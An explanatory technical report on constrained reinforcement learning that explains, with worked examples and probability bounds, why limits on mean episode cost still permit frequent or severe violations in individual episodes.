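# Why limits on expected cost in constrained reinforcement learning still allow frequent and severe violations in single episodes

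## What an expected-cost constraint requires

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of harm, the safety cost, within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among its promising uses. The limit usually applies to the average cost over many runs, not to each run. A program can therefore meet the limit even if many runs exceed it slightly or a few exceed it by a large amount.

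At each time step, the program, or agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which measures progress on the task. The agent chooses according to a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in every state. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to the end or the time limit, and its return, R, is the sum of its rewards. During training, an algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts it to raise the average return. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that reinforcement learning suits problems in which people can score behaviour more easily than they can work out the best behaviour.

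### A robot among hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a suite of safety tasks that extends Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. In its PointGoal1 task, for example, a small simulated robot drives around a flat area towards a goal. It has one motor for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards, so an action is a pair of numbers. It senses the state through 48 lidar readings, which show how near the surrounding objects are, and 12 readings from its own motion sensors. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward for each step is the reduction in the robot's distance to the goal, multiplied by a constant, with a bonus on arrival. A new goal then appears elsewhere, and the robot continues until the episode ends at 1,000 steps.

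The area contains eight hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through. The reward has no term for entering a hazard, but doing so incurs a cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, the raw hazard cost grows as the robot moves from the edge of a circle to its centre, but a default setting converts every cost to 1 or 0. One step just inside the edge therefore incurs the same cost as one step at the centre. The area also contains a vase, but hitting it incurs no cost at this level of difficulty.

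The episode cost, C, is the sum of the step costs. Here it is the number of steps that the robot spends inside hazards, from 0 to 1,000. The budget, d, is the limit on cost. Ji and colleagues set it at 25, or 2.5% of the steps in an episode, for all the constrained algorithms they tested. Ray and colleagues had left the threshold to the human designer, so the task itself does not determine this value.

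Ray and colleagues give two reasons for using a budget instead of subtracting a penalty for hazards from the reward. First, a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not address safety during training. They add that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas a penalty has no standard equivalent.

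### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers usually credit to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone (this is what "Markov" means);
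- a reward and a non-negative cost for each step;
- a distribution of starting states;
- a maximum episode length, or horizon, H;
- a budget, d.

Without the cost and the budget, the list describes an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning. A CMDP may also have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough here. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

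**maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,**

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes that π could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use this form with H = 1,000 and d = 25, and Ray and colleagues posed the same optimisation problem. Ji and colleagues write the constraint in a discounted form, in which a cost at step t counts only γ^t, for a γ just below 1. With their training value of γ = 0.99, a hazard at step 500 would weigh less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. The costs that they report are nonetheless plain episode totals, and the budget of 25 applies to those.

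The inequality E[C] ≤ d determines which policies are allowed, not which episodes are. Two policies with the same mean cost either both satisfy the inequality or both violate it, however differently their costs are distributed across episodes.

Wachi and colleagues say that limits on expected cost are popular because they have the same structure as the objective, which is also an expected sum over steps. A limit on the worst episodes lacks this structure. Because both reward and cost enter as expected sums, the expected value of reward minus a multiple of cost equals the expected reward minus the same multiple of the expected cost, and methods built to maximise reward need little change to handle the constraint. The most common ones multiply cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

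### One policy, many episode costs

A single policy produces a distribution of episode costs because the starting state, the policy's choice of actions and the environment's response can all be random. In PointGoal1, the random starting state is enough to make costs vary, because the simulator draws a new layout of goal and hazards from a continuous range at the start of every episode. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated trained policies, they removed the randomness from the robot's choices by having the robot always take the policy's average action, but costs could still differ between layouts.

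Take an invented policy whose behaviour ten episodes represent exactly. Sorted from lowest to highest, their costs are:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 46 | 110 |

The costs add up to 230, so the mean is 23. The policy satisfies E[C] ≤ 25.

The violation probability, which some papers call the outage probability, is the share of episodes with C above d. Episodes 8, 9 and 10 exceed 25, so it is 0.3. It measures how often episodes exceed the limit, not by how much. If episode 10 had a cost of 300 instead of 110, the violation probability would still be 0.3, though the mean would rise to 42.

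The quantile for a share α, called Value-at-Risk (VaR) in finance, is the lowest cost level that no more than a share α of episodes exceeds. Under the invented policy, one episode in ten costs more than 46, so VaR at 0.1 is 46. Two in ten cost more than 30, so VaR at 0.2 is 30. Limiting the violation probability to α is the same as requiring VaR at α to be at most d. With d = 25, the policy fails this test at α = 0.2, where VaR is 30, and passes at α = 0.3, where VaR is 20.

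Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth is episode 10 alone, so CVaR is 110. At α = 0.2, it is the mean of 46 and 110, which is 78. If the worst share is not a whole number of episodes, the least costly episode in it counts only in part. The worst quarter of ten episodes is two and a half episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.25 is (110 + 46 + half of 30) ÷ 2.5 = 68.4. Formally, CVaR is the average of the quantiles of C over the top share α of the distribution. At α = 1, it is the ordinary mean of all episodes, 23.

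CVaR at α is never lower than VaR at α. If a policy's CVaR at 0.1 is at most 25, it can therefore go over budget in at most a tenth of its episodes. Tetteh and Fleming call such a policy tail-safe, where the tail is the high-cost end of the distribution.

Many authors index CVaR by the share of episodes left out, so they write 0.9 where this report writes 0.1. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CVaR for a related but different quantity, the expected excess over the budget, which counts episodes within budget as zero. Three of the ten episodes above exceed the budget, by 5, 21 and 85, so the average excess over all ten is 11.1.

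### Ninety free episodes and ten costly ones

Tetteh and Fleming give a simpler example of what the mean doesn't measure. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is under the budget of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 100. The table compares this policy with the invented one and with a steady policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode.

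| Measure | Ten-episode policy | 90 at cost 0, 10 at cost 100 | Always cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Violation probability (d = 25) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.1 | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between the last two policies. VaR at 0.1 ranks them in the wrong order for anyone worried about bad episodes. Exactly a tenth of the episodes under the first of the two cost more than 0, so its VaR at that level is still 0. At 0.05 it would be 100. Among these four measures, only the violation probability and CVaR rank the steady policy as safer, and only CVaR reflects how costly the bad episodes are.

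Whether the two policies differ in safety depends on how harm accumulates. Ray and colleagues defend the average cost over a whole training run as a measure, arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. That is reasonable if every step in a hazard does the same small damage, whichever episode it falls in. But the argument fails if damage compounds within an episode, as it would for a robot that can survive 30 steps of heat but not 100. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected cost because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

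Rare costly episodes are also easy to miss. A random sample of ten episodes from the 90/10 policy would include no costly ones about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the policy would then look safe. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes for each trained policy, but their estimate of CVaR at 0.1 is still an average of only the ten highest costs.

### Three meanings of "violation"

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning use the word "violation" for three different events.

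In the first usage, a violation occurs when the mean exceeds d. Ray and colleagues measure it as the amount by which average episode cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not, scaled so that different tasks are comparable. The 90/10 policy scores zero. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) measures violation over a whole training run. It subtracts the limit from the mean cost of the 48 episodes in each round of training, adds up the differences, and replaces a negative total with zero. Low costs can therefore offset high ones both within a round and between rounds.

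In the second usage, a violation is a single episode whose own cost exceeds d. Jiang and colleagues use the word this way when they penalise only the episodes that break the cost limit. The strictest constraint on single-episode cost in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires C ≤ d with probability 1.

In other papers, a violation is a single unsafe step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, so it proposes checking each action against a threshold before the agent carries it out. *SB-TRPO* (2025) rejects any positive budget for tasks in which no unsafe step is acceptable. A budget of d = 25, for example, allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

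The ten-episode policy has no violation in the first sense, three in the second and 230 in the third. The three senses coincide only when d is 0. Costs are never negative, so if their mean is zero, a costly episode or an unsafe step has probability zero. From here on, "violation" means an episode whose own cost exceeds d, the second sense, unless the text says otherwise.

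## What a limit on the mean implies for a single episode

A limit d on the mean cost does restrict single episodes to some extent, because costs cannot be negative. An episode's cost can fall below the limit by at most d, so low-cost episodes can offset only a limited excess in high-cost ones.

### How often an episode can exceed the budget

Markov's inequality expresses this as a bound on frequency. Suppose that a share p of episodes cost at least d each. Those episodes alone add at least p × d to the mean, and the others add at least zero, so E[C] is at least p × d. Dividing by d gives

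**P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C] / d.**

The same argument works for any positive cost level in place of d. The 90/10 policy, which costs 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, has a mean of 10. By Markov's inequality, at most 10/25 = 40% of its episodes can reach a cost of 25, and at most 10/100 = 10% can reach a cost of 100. The actual share is 10% at both levels, so the bound is loose at 25 and exact at 100.

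The bound from Markov's inequality weakens as the mean rises towards the budget d, and it equals 1 when E[C] = d. The expected-cost constraint allows a mean of exactly d, so the inequality gives no useful limit on how often a policy that satisfies the constraint will reach the budget.

An episode violates the budget when its cost exceeds d. Episodes cannot all cost more than their mean, so a policy whose mean cost is at most d cannot violate the budget in every episode, but it can do so in nearly all of them. In PointGoal1, costs are whole numbers, so an episode that violates a budget of 25 costs at least 26. A policy with a mean cost of at most 25 can therefore violate the budget in at most 25/26 of episodes, or 96%. A policy that costs 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and 0 in the other reaches this maximum. Its costs total 650 over 26 episodes, so its mean is exactly 25 and it satisfies the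 constraint.

Some theorems about constrained reinforcement learning hold "with high probability", but this doesn't mean that most episodes stay within the cost limit. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, guarantees with a chosen probability that every policy the algorithm runs during learning has an expected cost of at most d. That probability is over the randomness of learning. Even at 99% confidence, such a theorem would not rule out a policy whose cost exceeds d in 96% of episodes.

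### How far the worst episodes can exceed it

Similar reasoning limits severity. The worst share α of episodes adds α × CVaR to the overall mean, and the others add at least zero. Therefore

**CVaR at α ≤ E[C] / α.**

If the limit on mean cost is 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average 250, ten times the limit, and the worst twentieth can average 500. In PointGoal1, where an episode's cost can be at most 1,000, a robot could spend every step of one episode in forty inside hazards and still meet the limit if it avoided them completely in the other 39.

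CVaR reaches this ceiling when the worst share of episodes accounts for all of the cost. The 90/10 policy reaches its ceiling of 100. The ten-episode policy from the previous section has a mean of 23 and a ceiling of 230, but its CVaR is only 110 because the nine lower-cost episodes account for just over half of the total cost.

Trained policies can come fairly close to the ceiling. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for expected-cost limits, and evaluated them on PointGoal1. The mean cost was 19 and the CVaR at 0.1 was 139, against a ceiling of 190. The worst tenth of episodes therefore accounted for about 73% of all cost.

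### Frequent small overruns and rare large ones

At a fixed mean cost, frequency trades off against severity. Each row of the table describes a policy with a mean cost of exactly 25, where each episode incurs either zero cost or one fixed positive cost.

| Share of episodes over budget | Cost of each | Multiple of the budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 26 | 1.04 | 26 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 50 |
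| 25% | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 250 | 10 | 250 |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 250 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 40 | 250 |

The share multiplied by the cost is always 25, so halving the share doubles the cost. CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at 250 in the last three rows because the worst tenth of episodes begins to include zero-cost ones. Telling those policies apart would require a smaller α.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes frequent violations by policies that satisfy the mean limit to extreme events in the tail of the cost distribution. The table suggests that this needs qualifying, because at a fixed mean, fewer episodes can be violations when more of the total cost comes from extreme ones.

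It is useful to distinguish two patterns:

- **Frequent small overruns.** Many episodes, perhaps most, end slightly above d. The violation probability is high, but CVaR is only a little above the budget.
- **Rare large overruns.** A few episodes cost many times d. The violation probability is low, but CVaR is high.

A policy can show both. Of the three violations in the ten-episode policy, one costs 30 and another costs 110.

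The effect of a stricter limit depends on how cost varies between episodes. Suppose a designer lowers the limit on the mean from 25 to 24, and the policy's mean cost falls to match, but an episode still counts as a violation only if its cost is above 25. If every episode's cost is within 1 of the mean, this change removes all the violations. If the cost is instead 250 in a few episodes and 0 in the rest, the share of violations falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

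A policy with a lower mean cost can be more dangerous than one with a higher mean. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that can reach its goal by two paths. Path 1 has the lower average cost, but its cost distribution has a longer right tail, and its cost is more likely to exceed 10. If a cost above 10 is catastrophic, path 2 is safer, but a limit on the mean set between the two averages would allow only path 1.

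### What a guarantee from the mean would take

Markov's inequality can still provide a guarantee if the mean is far enough below the budget. To ensure that at most a share ε of episodes violate, it is enough to require

**E[C] ≤ εd.**

With d = 25, guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 10% requires a mean of at most 2.5. For 1%, the mean must be at most 0.25, or one unsafe step every four episodes on average. By the ceiling on CVaR, the same requirement also keeps CVaR at ε within the budget, so a policy with a mean of 2.5 is tail-safe in Tetteh and Fleming's sense, whatever the shape of its cost distribution.

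Wachi and colleagues use a version of this argument for tasks in which a single unsafe step counts as a failure. By Markov's inequality with a cost level of 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. They call the limit on the expected number a conservative approximation of the limit on the probability. Every policy that meets the limit on the expected number also meets the limit on the probability, but the reverse is not always true.

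*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the allowed failure probability, δ, in the cost. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this allows at most δ unsafe steps per episode on average. For δ = 0.1, that is 250 times stricter than allowing an average of 25.

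Discounting makes an exact guarantee harder to obtain, because an unsafe step at time T has a weight of only γ^T. The paper's corrected constant for this case amounts to lowering the limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps from δ to δγ^T. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the limit would be about four millionths.

Guarantees based on the mean also rule out many safe policies. A policy that has a cost of 10 in every episode never exceeds a budget of 25, but it fails the requirement even for ε = 0.1.

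### Adding the spread of costs

Unlike the mean, the standard deviation, σ, distinguishes this steady policy from the 90/10 policy. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of C from its mean. The steady policy has a σ of 0 and the 90/10 policy has a σ of 30. Cantelli's inequality uses σ and the mean, μ, to limit the probability of a cost at least t above the mean, for any t > 0:

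**P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).**

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a squared quantity:

1. Take any number u ≥ 0. If C − μ is at least t, then C − μ + u is at least t + u, and its square is at least (t + u)².
2. The square is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability is at most E[(C − μ + u)²] / (t + u)².
3. C − μ averages zero, so the numerator equals σ² + u².
4. The bound (σ² + u²) / (t + u)² holds for every u. It is smallest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ² / (σ² + t²).

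Now set t = d − μ, the gap between the mean and the budget. For the bound to be at most ε, the gap must satisfy

**d − μ ≥ √(1/ε − 1) × σ.**

For ε = 0.1, the square root is 3, so the mean must be three standard deviations below the budget. For ε = 0.01, the mean must be about ten below. The table compares these margins with Markov's requirement and with the margins that would be enough if costs were normally distributed.

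| Allowed violation probability, ε | Largest mean by Markov (d = 25) | Margin by Cantelli | Margin if costs are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3σ | 1.3σ |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 4.4σ | 1.6σ |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 7σ | 2.1σ |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.9σ | 2.3σ |

With a budget of 25, a policy with σ = 5 can therefore have a mean of up to 10 at ε = 0.1, four times the limit from Markov's inequality. But at ε = 0.01 the margin would be almost 50, so no mean could satisfy the condition.

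Tangri and Calliess (2026), who train policies with this condition in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that no bound based only on the mean and standard deviation can be tighter for distributions in general. For example, a policy that has a cost of 25 in a tenth of its episodes and 8⅓ in the rest has a mean of 10 and a σ of 5, and it reaches the budget as often as Cantelli's inequality allows. They also note that the largest possible VaR for a given mean and standard deviation equals the largest possible CVaR. Cantelli's condition at ε therefore keeps CVaR at ε within the budget too.

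But Cantelli's inequality does not use the fact that costs cannot be negative, and it is weaker than Markov's when σ² exceeds μ(d − μ). For the 90/10 policy, its upper bound on the share of episodes that reach the budget is 80%, compared with 40% from Markov's inequality and an actual share of 10%. The variance of the ten-episode policy is also too large for Cantelli's inequality to help.

Tangri and Calliess derive a reverse bound for when the mean cost μ is above the budget d. The probability that an episode violates the budget is then at least (μ − d)² / (σ² + (μ − d)²), where σ is the standard deviation of the episode cost. If the mean is 35, the budget 25 and σ is 20, at least 20% of episodes violate the budget. A mean within the budget, however, does not prove that no episodes violate it.

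Assuming that costs are normally distributed gives much smaller margins, but the assumption can be badly wrong. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021) presents an algorithm for expected-cost limits and suggests a margin of three standard deviations for users who also want to limit cost in individual runs. The paper calculates that, with this margin, at most about 0.1% of runs will exceed the budget if costs are normally distributed. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 10% will.

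Tangri and Calliess measured how far violation rates can exceed those predicted by a normal distribution. They trained policies on EcoAnt, in which a simulated four-legged robot must run on a limited battery, and on a version of PointGoal. After training, the cost limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. A normal distribution would predict violation probabilities of around one in a billion and one in ten million, but the actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. These are below the roughly 2.6% and 3.8% that Cantelli's inequality allows at those distances. Gao and colleagues also found that normal distributions fitted the cost tails in their training data poorly. The generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, usually fitted better.

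### When the mean is exactly at the budget

Maximising reward tends to push the mean cost up to d, as the next section explains. When the mean equals d and costs vary between episodes, the Markov and Cantelli bounds on the probability of a violation both equal 1, and the actual probability depends on the shape of the cost distribution.

If the mean cost is exactly d, the total excess in episodes above d equals the total shortfall in episodes below it, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, costs above d are as common as costs below it, so about half of the episodes violate the limit, or slightly fewer if some cost exactly d. If the distribution is skewed to the right, a smaller number of episodes far above d balance a larger number moderately below it, so violations are less frequent but more severe.

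The table shows four distributions with a mean of 25. It treats cost as continuous for the first three.

| Distribution of C | Violation probability (d = 25) | Mean cost of a violating episode | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 5 | 50% | 29 | 34 |
| Uniform from 0 to 50 | 50% | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| Exponential | 37% | 50 | 83 |
| 250 in a tenth of episodes, 0 in the rest | 10% | 250 | 250 |

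Under the exponential distribution, low costs are the most likely, and the probability falls by the same proportion with each further unit of cost. This distribution is an extreme case of a general result known as Grünbaum's inequality. *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality* (Fradelizi, Gavalakis and Rapaport, 2026) states that a random quantity with a log-concave distribution exceeds its mean with a probability between 1/e (37%) and 1 − 1/e (63%). A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a straight line or bends downwards. Such distributions have a single peak and no tail heavier than an exponential one, and they include the first three in the table.

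If costs roughly follow a distribution of this kind, a policy whose mean cost equals the budget will exceed the budget in at least 37% of its episodes. A much lower violation rate at the same mean suggests a different shape, such as one with a heavier tail or a separate cluster of very costly episodes.

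## Why the best policy under a mean limit spends the whole budget

In PointGoal1, the shortest way to the goal can run through a hazard, and a detour takes time the robot could have used to reach more goals. The robot can therefore earn more reward by accepting some cost. Wherever this holds, the policy with the highest expected reward has a mean cost of exactly d. At that mean, Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities give no useful bound on how often episodes go over budget.

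### Unused budget as forgone reward

A constraint is binding if the agent could earn more reward without it. A limit d on mean cost is therefore binding when every policy that maximises reward regardless of cost has a mean cost above d. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, every best policy under such a limit has a mean cost of exactly d.

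If a policy's mean cost is below the limit, mixing it with a policy that has a higher cost and earns more reward can improve it. Suppose the limit d is 25, the best policy without the limit has a mean cost of 65, and no policy within the limit earns as much reward. Running that policy in a fifth of episodes and a policy with a mean cost of 15 in the rest gives a mean cost of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25, which the limit allows. The mixture earns more expected reward than the policy with a mean cost of 15, so that policy cannot be the best one within the limit. The same argument rules out any other mean cost below 25.

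The Lagrange multiplier, λ, expresses this result as a price. Lagrangian methods look for the policy that maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and at the optimum the price satisfies

**λ × (E[C] − d) = 0.**

Complementary slackness means that either the Lagrange multiplier is zero or the mean cost equals the budget. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable expected reward rises as the budget grows. If the best policy leaves part of its budget unused, a larger budget would not increase expected reward, so the multiplier is zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the condition for any CMDP, with a separate multiplier for each cost limit.

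Episodes can be unsafe even when the Lagrange multiplier on the limit is zero. Suppose the 90/10 policy earns the most reward. Its mean cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, so the limit does not bind, and the optimisation does not reduce the cost of the high-cost episodes.

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a shortcoming. Their algorithm pushes the mean cost down when it is above d and up when it is below, and they count a smaller distance between the mean cost and d as better use of the budget. On a version of PointGoal1, their algorithm earned the most reward of the three they compared and kept the mean cost near the limit. The other two settled well below it, so training does not always reach the theoretical optimum. But under this measure, the margin that would protect single episodes counts as poor use of the budget. With d = 25, a mean cost of 2.5 guarantees that at most a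 tenth of episodes violate the budget, but its distance of 22.5 from the limit scores worse than the zero distance of a mean of 25.

### A limit of 1.95 that most episodes exceed

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of an optimal policy that violates the budget in most episodes. Each episode has two steps, and at each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward or cost. The limit on the mean cost is 1.95. An episode can cost only 0, 1 or 2, so it violates the budget exactly when the agent moves twice.

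According to Yang and colleagues, a Lagrangian method would produce a policy that moves with a probability of about 0.9 at each step, and so moves twice in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes. To show that the policy meets the limit, they give the expected cost of an episode that begins with a move, 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The mean over all episodes is lower, at 1.8.

That leaves 0.15 of the budget unused, so the policy is only approximately optimal. An exact optimum violates the budget more often, as a short calculation that is not in Yang and colleagues' paper shows:

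1. Reward equals cost in every episode, so the best policy under the limit has a mean cost of exactly 1.95.
2. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the agent moves zero times and once. An episode with no moves falls 2 short of the maximum cost, and an episode with one move falls 1 short. The average shortfall is 2 − 1.95, so 2p₀ + p₁ = 0.05.
3. The share of episodes within budget is p₀ + p₁, which cannot be more than 2p₀ + p₁. It is therefore at most 5%.

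Any exact optimum exceeds the limit in at least 95% of episodes. A policy that moves independently with probability 0.975 at each step exceeds it in 95.1%. A policy that, with probability 0.975, decides at the start to move twice, and otherwise stays throughout, exceeds it in 97.5%. Both have an expected reward of 1.95, so maximizing expected reward doesn't favor the first.

The example shows how frequent violations can be, but each one is small. A violating episode has a cost of 2, which is 0.05 over the limit, so raising the limit to 2 would remove every violation. However, an agent that had to stay within 1.95 in every episode could move only once and would earn 1, about half as much as under the mean limit.

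### Why the best policy may need to randomise

Other optimal policies include episodes that cost several times the budget. Suppose a robot can follow a cautious policy, which costs 0 and earns 10 in every episode, or a fast one, which costs 100 and earns 20. The budget is a mean cost of 25 per episode, so the robot can't always follow the fast policy. If it does so in a share w of episodes, the mean cost is 100w and the expected reward is 10 + 10w. The best choice is therefore the largest share the limit allows, w = 0.25, which earns 12.5 on average but makes one episode in four cost four times the budget.

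In this example, a larger budget makes violations more common until it reaches 100, at which point they disappear. At d = 50, half of the episodes have a cost of 100, and at d = 99, 99% do.

A graph shows why a mixture can be best. Each deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is a point with its mean cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies can give any point on the line segment between them, so all mixtures together fill a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. The limit is a vertical line at cost d. If the limit binds, the best policy is the highest point of the polygon on that line. Unless this point is a corner, it lies on an edge between two corners, one with a mean cost below d and one above. The slope of that edge is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which in the example is 10/100, or 0.1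 units of reward per unit of cost.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains results from Eitan Altman's book, notes that ruling out randomisation can lose a lot of reward, in the worst case as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a method for computing optimal mixtures of deterministic policies. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a problem with one limit has an optimal policy that randomises only once, at the start, between two deterministic policies that differ in only one state.

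Mixing helps only because the limit applies to an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) contrasts this with a budget that no possible path may exceed. Under that budget, any action the policy takes with positive probability must be safe on its own, because mixing it with a safer action does not lower the cost of the episodes in which the agent takes it.

The blog post also notes that random decisions are hard to justify to users in applications such as autonomous driving. But the violations would continue without the randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves that, for a single limit on a long-run average, a fixed rotation between policies can also be optimal. The robot could follow the fast policy in every fourth episode, and each of those episodes would still have a cost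 of 100.

An optimal deterministic policy can also exceed the limit in some episodes even when the agent has enough information to avoid it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two cave tunnels. Tunnel A earns more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. Before choosing, the rover receives a reading of tunnel A that is correct 80% of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the reading indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The two readings are equally likely, so a policy that always enters tunnel A has a mean cost of 5, which meets the limit, and this policy is optimal. In half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A after a reading that indicates rocks, even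 though its expected cost is then 8 and tunnel B is safe.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the form of the constraint, not to the algorithms. If the rover planned again after a reading of rocks, with the same limit of 5, it would choose tunnel B. The original plan is optimal only because the low expected cost after the other reading offsets the high expected cost after this one. Ordinary Markov decision processes have no such conflict, because they satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is also optimal. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimum that violates this principle, whereas constraints on each individual path avoid the problem.

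### Choosing a route by its mean cost

A mean limit can favour the more dangerous policy even when that policy earns no extra reward. This can happen in the two-path driving example from Jung and colleagues, where the path with the lower mean cost has the longer tail. They give no figures for the two distributions, so the ones here are invented. Path 1 has a cost of 4 on 90% of trips and 24 on the other 10%, for a mean of 6. Path 2 has a cost of 7 on every trip. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, only path 1 leads to catastrophes, on 10% of its trips.

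Suppose both paths earn a reward of 20. A Lagrangian method compares 20 − 6λ for path 1 with 20 − 7λ for path 2, leaving out the term λd that both share. Path 1 scores higher by λ for every positive λ, so no penalty on mean cost, however large, would make the car take path 2.

If the limit is set at the catastrophic level, d = 10, both paths satisfy it, and the choice between them depends on reward alone. Path 1 would be optimal if it were even slightly quicker and earned slightly more. Yang and colleagues make the general point that, of two policies that satisfy a mean limit, an expectation-based method favors the one with the higher return, even if its costs vary more.

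### What makes mean limits tractable

Researchers have good reasons to use mean limits despite these results. The main one is that they keep the problem linear. For a given policy, the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the expected number of steps per episode in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Multiplying each of these numbers by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the expected return. Doing the same with costs gives the mean cost:

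**E[R] = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and E[C] = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a).**

The rules that determine which occupancy measures are possible are also linear. The expected number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from any state, including itself. (In episodes of fixed length, the state includes the step number.) Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently when the environment is known and not too large. The problem becomes much harder if the policy must be deterministic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

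However, occupancy measures do not record which steps belong to the same episode. In an invented task with 1,000 steps and only one state, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action and an unsafe one that costs 1. One policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.025 at every step, independently. Its episodes usually cost between 15 and 35, and about 45% of them exceed a budget of 25. Another policy chooses at random at the start of each episode, with probability 0.025 of taking the unsafe action at all 1,000 steps and otherwise never taking it, so one episode in forty costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. A linear program over occupancy measures cannot distinguish the two policies, because they have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected reward and the same mean cost of 25.

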